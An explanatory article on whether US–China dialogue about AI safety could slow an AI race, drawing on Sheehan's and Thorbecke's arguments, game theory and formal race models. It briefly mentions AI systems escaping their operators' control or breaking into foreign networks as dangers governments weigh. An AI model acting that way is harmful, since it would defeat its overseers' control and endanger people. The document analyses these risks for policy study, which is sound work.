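# US–China dialogue on AI safety: can seeing what the other side fears slow an AI race?

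## The argument for mutual visibility

Mutual visibility between the United States and China means that each government knows what the other fears from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it manages those dangers. The two countries build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each treats the technology as critical to a wider contest for power. Both also face the same hazards from systems that could escape their operators' control or help someone make a biological weapon or break into infrastructure. Guarding against these hazards takes time, and a government that believes its rival is skipping the work has a reason to skip it too. This pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead is usually called race dynamics.

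In 2026 two writers argued that regular talks could weaken the pressure without trust and without a treaty. Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, took up his point in her column for Bloomberg Opinion. Put together, their argument runs like this:

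1. Each government knows little about the tests and safeguards that the other applies to its AI systems.
2. Lacking that knowledge, leaders assume the worst: that the other side has given up on safety in order to build the most powerful system first.
3. The assumption serves officials and companies as an excuse to hurry.
4. Regular talks supply some of the missing knowledge.
5. The excuse weakens, and each government attends to the dangers out of self-interest.

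Thorbecke quotes Sheehan's claim that ignorance leads to worst-case assumptions. She herself describes suspicion as an excuse for reckless acceleration. Sheehan is more guarded, and claims only that awareness of the other side's practices can reduce some of the race dynamics.

Official talks have barely begun. After a two-year halt, the governments held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Their presidents then agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. In November the presidents also reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but it does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's word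 for AI). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but apparently no report had confirmed by early December that it took place.

Both writers wanted the talks kept well away from trade. Sheehan wanted the United States to walk out if Chinese officials offered more safety work in return for looser controls on chip exports, because a government that does safety work as a grudging concession will do it badly. Thorbecke makes the same argument about tariffs. The dialogue nonetheless began inside the trade consultations, an early departure from what they proposed.

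Apart from visibility, Sheehan wants the two countries to get better at safety by learning from each other. American researchers have more experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, and Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing. Sharing these lessons would make systems safer even if neither government changed its opinion of the other, whereas visibility is supposed to work by changing what each side believes about its rival.

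His account contains some tension. He expects each country to reduce the risks because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Taken strictly, that makes visibility unnecessary, since a government that would test its models anyway has no need to know that its rival tests too. The two ideas are consistent only if self-interest supports a certain amount of safety work and the fear of falling behind reduces that amount. Visibility could then restore the work lost to fear. Neither writer estimates how much work that is.

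### Confidence in understanding

Sheehan thinks trust between the two powers is unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants the talks to build each side's confidence in the other's understanding of the technology, the risks and the ways to limit them, rather than in its intentions. In his example, a Chinese official says that Beijing takes some risk "very seriously" and tests for it. The Americans cannot take the official's word, but during a dialogue they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on guardrails.

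He mostly leaves the reader to work out why this is so, but the reason is probably that follow-up questions are hard to bluff through. Any delegation can learn to say that its laboratories test for dangerous biological knowledge. It is much harder to improvise answers about what the testers asked the model to do, what result would have stopped the release, which tests turned out to be useless, and who had the authority to hold the product back. People who have done the work know these details, some of them embarrassing, and specialists across the table notice when they are missing.

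Sheehan grants that understanding a danger does not guarantee action. He would combine what the other side understands with an analysis of its interests to estimate what it might do. Understanding is most likely to lead to prevention when the danger falls on whoever builds the system. A government that understands how a model might escape its operators' control has its own reasons to prevent it, since the damage would probably start at home. Understanding may have the opposite effect for a system that breaks into foreign networks on command, because a government that grasps the power of such a tool may want it more. An honest conversation could therefore leave both delegations reassured about the first danger and alarmed about the second.

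A ministry may also have well-informed experts whom the president or party leadership ignores, and the experts themselves may be unsure whether their leaders listen. Sheehan gives no case in which a conversation of this kind revealed real understanding that later conduct confirmed, so for now the claim rests on his judgement.

### The security dilemma and two games

The argument draws on the security dilemma, a concept in international relations that John Herz named in 1950. No authority stands above states, so each must protect itself. When one state acquires weapons for defence, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in response, leaving all of them less safe even though none wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell a defensive posture from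 an offensive one. AI appears to meet the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them.

In Sheehan's version of the security dilemma, a state worries that its rival is careless, rather than that it will attack as in the classic version. It may also worry that carelessness will let the rival win the AI race. A careless rival can do harm without being hostile, since an AI catastrophe in one country could spill into the other. So Sheehan can set intentions aside and still hope to ease some of the fear.

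Reassurance also has limits in the older theory. Jervis distinguished a spiral between two frightened states from the case in which one state intends to expand. In that case, reassurance only encourages it to continue. Game theorists make a similar distinction using two simple games in which each player chooses between restraint and racing.

In an assurance game, each side most prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two governments in such a game can race for years even though both would prefer to stop, because neither believes the other wants to stop too. Changing those beliefs is enough to change their choices, so letting each side see what the other fears can help slow the race.

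In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. If Washington learned that Beijing was holding back, it would still have reason to race and would gain more by doing so. Restraint is easier to sustain when the two sides expect to face the same choice again, because each can punish a breach later, but only if it can detect the breach.

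So the value of visibility depends heavily on which game the two governments think they are in, and they may disagree. The risk of losing control of a very powerful system resembles the assurance game, because nobody benefits from reaching a disaster first. If a lead brings lasting military or economic dominance, preferences shift towards those of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither writer uses these terms, but Thorbecke assumes the assurance game in the closing image of two sides racing in the dark toward a cliff.

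### Talk, signals and checks

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be useful between parties who want the same outcome, such as two people arranging where to meet. It is much less useful between rivals, because a government that intends to race has good reason to claim restraint. In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the US was not trying to strangle China or bring down its regime, but that it did insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He may well have been sincere, but an insincere official could have said the same things.

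A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice for a side with hostile intentions to imitate. A government would send one if it held back its best model for months of safety tests and let its rival see that it had. The conversations Sheehan has in mind fall somewhere between a costly signal and mere talk. A government would find it difficult to give informed answers without having done the work, but one that had done it could easily give them while planning to ignore the results. An American delegation could therefore treat such answers as good evidence of understanding but weak evidence of anything else.

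Diplomats also distinguish confidence-building measures from verification. A confidence-building measure is an agreed exchange of information or rule of conduct that lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons or technology. Advance notice of a military exercise is a standard example. Verification means independently checking that a declaration is true or a promise has been kept, as inspectors do when they count missiles. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that AI dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure.

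November's understanding on military AI illustrates what remains unsettled without verification. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and leader of the American side in the talks, said that both presidents want a human involved before any major military operation begins. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have yet to agree on which operations count as major. Closer checks would create a transparency–security trade-off, because whatever lets a rival confirm compliance may also show it how to copy or attack the system.

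Who takes part in the talks also matters. Track I talks are between governments. Track 1.5 talks mix outside experts with officials attending in a private capacity, and Track II talks include only non-officials. Thorbecke counts a dozen informal discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 and wants many more. Sheehan would leave the less sensitive subjects to Track II. Scientists at such meetings can go into more detail than a minister would, but they cannot commit their governments and may not know everything their governments know.

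### Four things to learn about a rival

A government could learn four different things from all this talking:

- capability information: how advanced the rival's AI systems are;
- risk assessment: which dangers the rival judges to be real, how large and how near;
- safety effort: the testing, safeguards and rules that the rival applies, at some cost in speed;
- intentions: what the rival means to do with its systems, and whether it would hold back if others did.

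Sheehan and Thorbecke want each side to see the other's risk assessments and safety efforts. Other advocates of dialogue are less careful about what they seek. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials recommend the talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Information about advances reveals capabilities, and an attacker would first want to know about vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this argument would have a fair reason to decline the talks.

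The evidence differs for each of the four. Outsiders can judge capability in part by testing released models. But this knowledge may speed up a race, because a government that learns its lead is narrow has less reason to pause. McGuire observes that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks.

A country's assessment of AI risk shows in its speeches, research and regulation, which need careful reading. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. She calls this Beijing's biggest concern. This is a fear of what Americans might do in the name of safety, so it is a judgement about American intentions more than about AI.

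Outsiders can count some signs of safety effort. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with at least one release over the past year. This count does not measure how demanding the evaluations were. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two governments to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

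The other side's intentions are the hardest to learn. They may not be settled, and a new leader or breakthrough can change them.

Success with one of the four does not imply success with the others. A government may fear a loss of control and do almost nothing about it, or it may test its models thoroughly for censorship purposes. Likewise, proof that two rivals once misjudged each other's arsenals would not show that they misjudged each other's caution.

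### Where the argument could fail

Evidence could break the chain at any of several links.

1. The governments must really be short of information. China publishes its AI rules, researchers track what companies disclose, and both states run intelligence services. Sheehan's answer is that people far away often wildly misunderstand a foreign system of rules, in which case the scarce thing is explanation and facts are plentiful.

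2. Leaders must fill the gap with the worst assumption. They might instead hardly think about the other side's safeguards at all, and race for other reasons.

3. The assumption must affect decisions. Thorbecke herself doubts this for the companies: their leaders point to China, she writes, while the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. Trump, for his part, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A wish to lead can survive the news that one's rival is careful.

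4. Talks must convey something accurate. Officials who suspect a trap will say little, and officials who bargain over tariffs in the same negotiations have a motive to dress up what they say about safety.

5. What they convey must be reassuring. Sheehan speaks of learning which safety practices the other country employs "(or not employed)", and an honest exchange could confirm that a rival has done very little. The worst assumption would then have become a finding.

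6. A reassured government must behave differently, and must bring its companies along. On 16 November, days before the summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

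7. The talks must not give away more than they gain. Sheehan admits that only a fine line may separate knowing how to test for a dangerous ability from knowing how to build it. He would still share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. The percentages are hypothetical, and a negotiator with a real technique to share would have to guess at both of them.

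## What formal models of races say about information

A formal model of a race reduces each government to a few choices and assigns a number to every outcome. The numbers are too crude to guide policy, but building a model requires an author to state what each side wants and what it knows, and whether information helps or harms depends on both.

In this example, two governments each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. The invented payoffs below show what each outcome is worth to the government choosing in that row.

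| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, since mutual restraint is best and restraining alone is worst. Let p be the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so restraint is better when p exceeds two-thirds. If p is 50%, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the government races. If talks raise p to 75%, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so it holds back.

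A shift of the same size from 25% to 50% would not change the choice, so talks between very suspicious governments could go well and still have no visible effect. How sure a government must be of its rival before it holds back also depends on the payoffs. The threshold rises to about 86% if restraining alone is worth −4 instead of 0, and to 80% if racing alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3.

If the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint whatever the government believes about its rival. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

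The example takes the first government's belief about its rival as given. But the rival's choice depends on what it believes about the first government, which depends on what the first government believes about the rival, and so on. Economists have worked out where this regress can lead.

### How a small fear spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two states that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each state knows its own cost of building, in money or other goals forgone, but not the other's. A state that builds alone gains only a small advantage, so almost every state would prefer that neither built. But a state that doesn't build while the other does suffers a loss greater than any possible cost of building. A few states, the committed racers, have such low costs that they build whatever the other side does.

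In an example with invented numbers, the cost of building is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the loss from being caught unarmed is 2, and the advantage from building alone is 0.01. Only 1% of states are then committed racers. But every other state faces a 1% chance of meeting one, which makes building worthwhile for any state whose cost is below about 0.03, so about 3% of states will build. Each state can work this out too, and a 3% chance of facing an armed rival makes building worthwhile for any state whose cost is below about 0.07. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 15%, 31% and 62%, and then to every state. The model has a single equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that neither side would want to change on its own, in which both states are certain to build. Every state, even a committed racer, would have been better off if neither had built.

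The chain reaction requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For any cost c, the probability that a state's cost is c or lower, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least c. Evenly spread costs meet this condition. When low-cost states are rare enough, the chain reaction stops before it reaches every state, and some restraint can survive.

The chain also fails to start if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. With the numbers above, one state with a publicly known cost above 0.03 is enough. That state can hold back, and so can every rival except a committed racer. This is encouraging for Sheehan's idea, because a government that fears a rushed system would escape its control has a higher cost of racing. It might even be enough for one government to make its fears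 unmistakable, without the other revealing as much. But common knowledge is hard to establish, and a statement in a closed meeting is far from sufficient.

### What free statements can do

Talk looks like a poor remedy here, because every state wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever its own plans, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection in 1990. It applies to the opening example, where a government that means to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races too.

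Baliga and Sjöström show that the simplest answer to Aumann fails, because an arms race is certain if the states with low costs admit to being hawks and the rest call themselves doves. Their solution sorts states into three groups. Very tough states, including the committed racers, build against any state that seems peaceful. Fairly tough states mainly want to match the other side. Normal states build only if they are almost sure the other side will.

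Before choosing whether to build weapons, each state sends a message that carries no penalty. Fairly tough states send an aggressive message, and all others send a conciliatory one. If both messages are aggressive, neither state builds, because each has learned that the other is willing to hold back if its rival does. If one is aggressive and the other conciliatory, both states build. If both are conciliatory, normal states hold back, but a very tough state builds and catches a normal rival unarmed.

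No state gains by switching to a different message. A normal state that sounded aggressive would end up in more arms races. A very tough state does best by sending the same message as normal states, since that leaves most of its rivals unarmed. A fairly tough state accepts a higher risk of a race in exchange for knowing what the other will do. As the advantage of being the only one to build shrinks, committed racers become rare, nearly all states are normal, and the probability of a race drops from one to almost zero.

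The result holds only if committed racers are scarce and normal states put up with an occasional betrayal. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a betrayal is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler accepted a limit of 35% of the British fleet without intending to respect it. The two sides must also read the messages in the same way. The model has another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the talk, and a third in which talk produces peace only about half the time. Players in laboratory experiments often coordinate after talking, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. If both sides are known to prefer building whatever the other does, talk is useless.

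Foreign ministries seem unlikely to follow a script in which two aggressive statements lead to peace. But the theorem does disprove the general claim that statements between rivals can never convey information if making them carries no penalty.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In his model of crisis bargaining, a threatened state can arm, look for allies or strike first, as well as give way or stand firm. Under these conditions, an adversary's cheap talk can change how others see its intentions, probably because a hostile statement provokes such responses and is therefore risky to make.

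### Reassurance at a price

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states reassure each other through actions as well as words. As Baliga and Sjöström summarise his 1997 model, "greedy" states want war, security seekers want peace, and a rival can learn from a state's early arming which kind it faces. With only two kinds of state there is no chain reaction, and security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argued that where distrust is deeper, reassurance requires costly signals, such as a conciliatory gesture that an untrustworthy government would be unwilling to make.

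How much a government must give up to make the gesture depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose the opening example also includes an exploiter, a government that gets 5 from racing alone, while an honest government still gets 3. There are two rounds, and both sides will race in the second unless the first builds some trust. A government that opens with restraint, thinking its rival equally likely to restrain or race, expects 2 from that round. An honest government would expect 2.5 from racing and an exploiter 3.5, so by showing restraint the honest government gives up 0.5 and the exploiter 1.5.

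Trust then raises the honest government's payoff in the second round from 2 to 4, and the exploiter's from 2 to 5. If the rounds are equally important, the exploiter will give up 1.5 in the first round to gain 3 in the second. Since both governments then show restraint, restraint is no evidence of honesty. If the second round counts for only a third as much as the first, the honest government gives up 0.5 to gain 0.67, but the exploiter would have to give up 1.5 to gain 1. Only the honest government then shows restraint in the first round, which makes restraint good evidence of honesty.

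A gesture is therefore informative when a state gives up a lot now compared with what it could seize later. With very powerful AI, what a state gives up now may be small compared with what it could seize later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use such AI to threaten their survival. They find that sunk costs, which a state incurs up front whatever it does next, are a poor signal. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept.

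Penalties for breaking a promise are better in principle, because they fall only on the state that breaks it. But the usual penalty is a damaged reputation, and a state that dominates all others may not care about that. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They concede that this is far outside normal policy and the assets might never be valuable enough.

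In formal models of races, private diplomatic assurances count as cheap talk. Repeating them still has some use, because leaders and their aims change, and regular contact gives a rival fresh evidence about both. Adversaries may also need less reassurance in practice than in the hardest version of the problem, because they are unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all.

Patell and Guest focus on preventing a war and Sheehan on preventing carelessness, which affects how much a signal must prove. A government that tests its models thoroughly shows that it is not careless, and that may be enough for Sheehan's purposes. But the testing reveals little about the government's intentions, since an exploiter that feared accidents would also test its models.

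### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Learning how capable a rival is can have quite different effects from learning what it wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

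Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a simple case, two teams are at full enmity, their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team trims its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and a win is worth s, so it gains 0.01s. It also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss are equal when s is 0.5. The paper's general formula also gives 0.5 here. It is µ/(en), where µ is the top of the capability range, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams.

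When both capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, because with any more, a rival that took none would overtake it. Its safety level therefore equals the gap between the teams. With each team's capability picked at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages one-third, so average safety falls to one-third and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The paper's formula for this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same risk.

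In this case, all the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capability, and openness between them makes no difference on average. If each team knows its own capability and keeps it secret, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so safety again averages one-third.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams under other assumptions:

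| Enmity and capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger rises the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, though their detailed results are more mixed. Danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but that is hardly an option for two governments that measure their own systems. The useful comparison for them is between secrecy and openness, and openness is safer in the last row, where enmity is lower.

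Under secrecy, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. If capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. A wider range of capabilities makes both situations less likely, but it reduces the chance of two weak teams much faster than the chance of a close race. McGuire describes China as close behind the United States, which resembles the close race.

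All teams in this model agree on how dangerous the technology is, and each can calculate the safety level the others will choose, so no team misjudges a rival's caution. The model therefore cannot test Sheehan's claim that governments imagine their rivals to be more reckless than those rivals really are. Its warning is about information on capabilities, which the former officials in Chow's article hoped to get from the talks.

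### Luck, and how close the race is

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A parameter called decisiveness measures how reliably a small lead results in victory. In this model, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

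Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, because the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners on safety. But states that turn out to be close together cut safety drastically, since a small cut might decide the race. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and less safe above that. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

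They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and they spent heavily on it. The Americans later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the haste even if decisiveness had not changed.

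Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as a case in which secrecy prevented a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, largely in secret. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and did not rush to catch up. The researchers chose such cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases can't count as a test of it.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. One extension, which is closer to the American and Chinese situation, lets the loser run dangerous tests too. Each side then gains less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. Two countries that both train very powerful systems are surely in this position.

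The other extension lets states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Safety rises with states' average fear of disaster. A cautious state also takes fewer precautions if its rival is less worried about disaster than if its rival is equally worried. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a difference between democracies and autocracies, citing evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, but the same logic applies to any two governments that judge a danger differently. This extension is the closest their model comes to Sheehan's argument, because it makes one side's precautions depend on how much the other side fears disaster.

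The states in this model don't choose what to reveal, and each knows how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. If the state is wrong about what its rival believes, talks might correct the mistake without either side disclosing a capability.

### Watching a rival over time

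In the models of technology races so far, each team or state sets its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while each watches the other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

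Two evenly matched firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research moves at half of top speed, so profits grow by 5% if both pace themselves. Both firms are then worse off racing once the yearly risk of disaster passes 5%. But one of them might still gain by racing ahead alone, so a shared interest in pacing may not be enough to sustain it.

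When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in the opening example. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race would still be possible even if safety research moved almost as fast as development.

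In this model, information about a rival's capabilities makes pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that firms can hide a new system for a fixed time before releasing it. The longer they can hide it, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing becomes to sustain. Looking inside each other's laboratories would have a drawback for governments that it does not have for the firms in this model, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled that drawback for arms control.

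### Why the results differ

In one model, free talk can nearly eliminate an arms race. In another, knowledge makes a race more dangerous, and in a third, secrecy has that effect. These findings are compatible because the models differ in what the players learn and what they can do with it.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states exchange hints about their preferences. Most of them would be content with mutual restraint, so the hints calm a fear that was mostly mistaken. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn about each other's capabilities in a contest that one of them must win. Neither team can propose to stop, so learning that the contest is close only leads both to take fewer safety precautions. The same information helps firms police cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they can respond to a rival that speeds up by speeding up themselves. If Armstrong's teams had many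 rounds and could respond to each other, capability information could start to support restraint.

None of these models varies how much each side knows about its rival's risk assessments and safety effort when each may have underestimated them, which is the knowledge Sheehan and Thorbecke want to supply. Risk assessments are easier to fit into such models, since fear of a disaster enters a government's payoffs, and Baliga and Sjöström show how news about payoffs can stop a spiral. Safety effort is harder. A government that learns that its rival spends months on testing has some reason to relax and test more itself, but it may also conclude that the rival will be slow and that this is a good moment to get ahead. In the opening example, a government that gets 3 from racing alone would react the first way, and one that gets 5 would react the second way.

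### Which game the two governments are in

Recent papers on AI races assume different payoffs, and most of their conclusions follow from those assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) It measures a country's security as the country's own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that slows down for safety loses if its rival keeps going, so both reduce safety towards the minimum. The formula has no term for an AI disaster, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a future one. A reader who thinks loss of control is also an immediate risk has no reason to accept the result.

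*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a catastrophe, and its players race however large the catastrophe is. This can happen when the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it and each side expects the other to go ahead regardless. Each side's choice then depends only on the prize for being first. This result depends largely on the expectation that the rival will not stop, which new information could change.

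By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that mutual restraint serves every state's interest, because a race to superintelligence could lead to war. It cites a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argues that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

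More mathematics won't decide between them, because a government's payoffs depend on judgements about the future, such as how likely a loss of control is, how long a lead would last and what the winner would do with it. Officials within one government may disagree on these. If racing alone is worth 3 to one government and 5 to the other, the first holds back once it is reassured and gets 0 when the second races.

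We can't infer which game the US and China are playing from their present conduct either. If two governments in an assurance game each think the other is only 50% likely to stop, they will race just as two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would. The two pairs would behave differently only if each government became convinced that the other was holding back, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had grounds to believe that.

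## Experiments on communication and on taking the rival's view

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and so knows which game the players are in. Some players can talk before they choose and others cannot. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their choices comes from the talking. Such experiments can show how much talking helps in each game, but not which game Washington and Beijing are in.

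In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let pairs of players send non-binding messages about what they meant to do. Only one player sent a message in one-way communication, while both did at the same time in two-way communication.

One of their games was an assurance game in which the safe option paid the same whatever the partner did. When both players sent messages, pairs reliably reached the better outcome. A message from only one player did not ensure it, probably because the sender heard nothing back and could not tell whether the partner believed it. There is a similar difference between a government that publishes its AI safety rules and two governments that discuss them.

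Another of their games added a cooperative option that paid well if both players chose it, though either could earn more by abandoning it. One-way messages helped pairs reach the better equilibrium. Two-way messages did not always reduce the number of failures, so more communication can apparently cause confusion when players have more options to promise.

The assurance game in this experiment was also an easy test, because a player who meant to take the safe option gained nothing by lying. In the earlier example of two governments, a government that plans to race does gain by lying. Experiments on assurance games agree that talk improves coordination, but they conflict somewhat on how much.

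### Fear and greed

Governments debate internally before they talk to each other. Bornstein and Gilula (2003), in *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, reproduced this with pairs of three-person groups. The members of each group talked among themselves, met the other group, and then talked among themselves again. Each player then decided individually whether to join their group's effort against the other group.

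Some groups played an assurance game, in which only fear gives a side reason to compete, and others played chicken, in which only greed does. Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A side does best if it presses on and the other gives way, but if both press on, both get their worst outcome. The earlier example becomes chicken if racing alone is worth 5 and racing together is worth −1. A government would then race if its rival held back, and hold back if its rival raced.

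No player in any group chose to compete in the assurance game, while 78% did in chicken. Bornstein, Mingelgrin and Rutte ran both games without talks between the teams in *The Effects of Within-Group Communication on Group Decision and Individual Choice* (1996), and most teams competed in each. Comparing separate experiments is a rough method, but the fall from most teams to none in the assurance game is hard to attribute to chance. It also fits Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that free talk can calm rivals who would mostly be content with mutual restraint.

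The failure in chicken matters because an AI race might be a game of chicken. Suppose both governments expect catastrophe if they both race, and a lasting lead for the winner if only one does. Each will then give way only if it thinks the other won't. A government that shows its rival how much it fears a catastrophe signals that it will give way, so the rival can press on with more confidence.

If a single reckless developer can cause the catastrophe without anyone racing against it, racing alone loses much of its appeal, and the game becomes more like an assurance game again. So it matters which danger the two delegations discuss, and whether they agree that it also threatens a side that races alone.

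### Gestures and shifting power

A government that distrusts a rival's statements may still learn from the rival's actions. Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory experiment modeled on the security dilemma. Reassuring signals worked, but less well than the theory predicted, and their effect depended on how much trust the players had at the start. That is discouraging for the US and Chinese governments, which have little trust now.

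Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong (HKU), ran three experiments on costly signals, which are summarised on HKU's *Faculty members* page. Players with strong resolve were more willing to sink costs to prove it, but their opponents did not back down, though the senders had expected them to. The signals were threats. If reassurance works the same way, Washington could delay a model for months of testing without Beijing drawing any conclusion from the delay.

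Quek later had more success with what he calls reducible costs, which a sender incurs at once but can recover by behaving as promised. A large testing centre for AI models would be an example, since its builder could recover the expense only by using it. Quek found that such costs could make a signal more credible even when they were low, whereas the other kinds of signal he tested needed high costs.

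Another of Quek's experiments is a more direct problem for the argument from visibility. He varied two supposed causes of war. One was private information, where a player knew something its opponent did not. The other was a commitment problem, where a side growing stronger could not bind itself not to use its strength later. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference.

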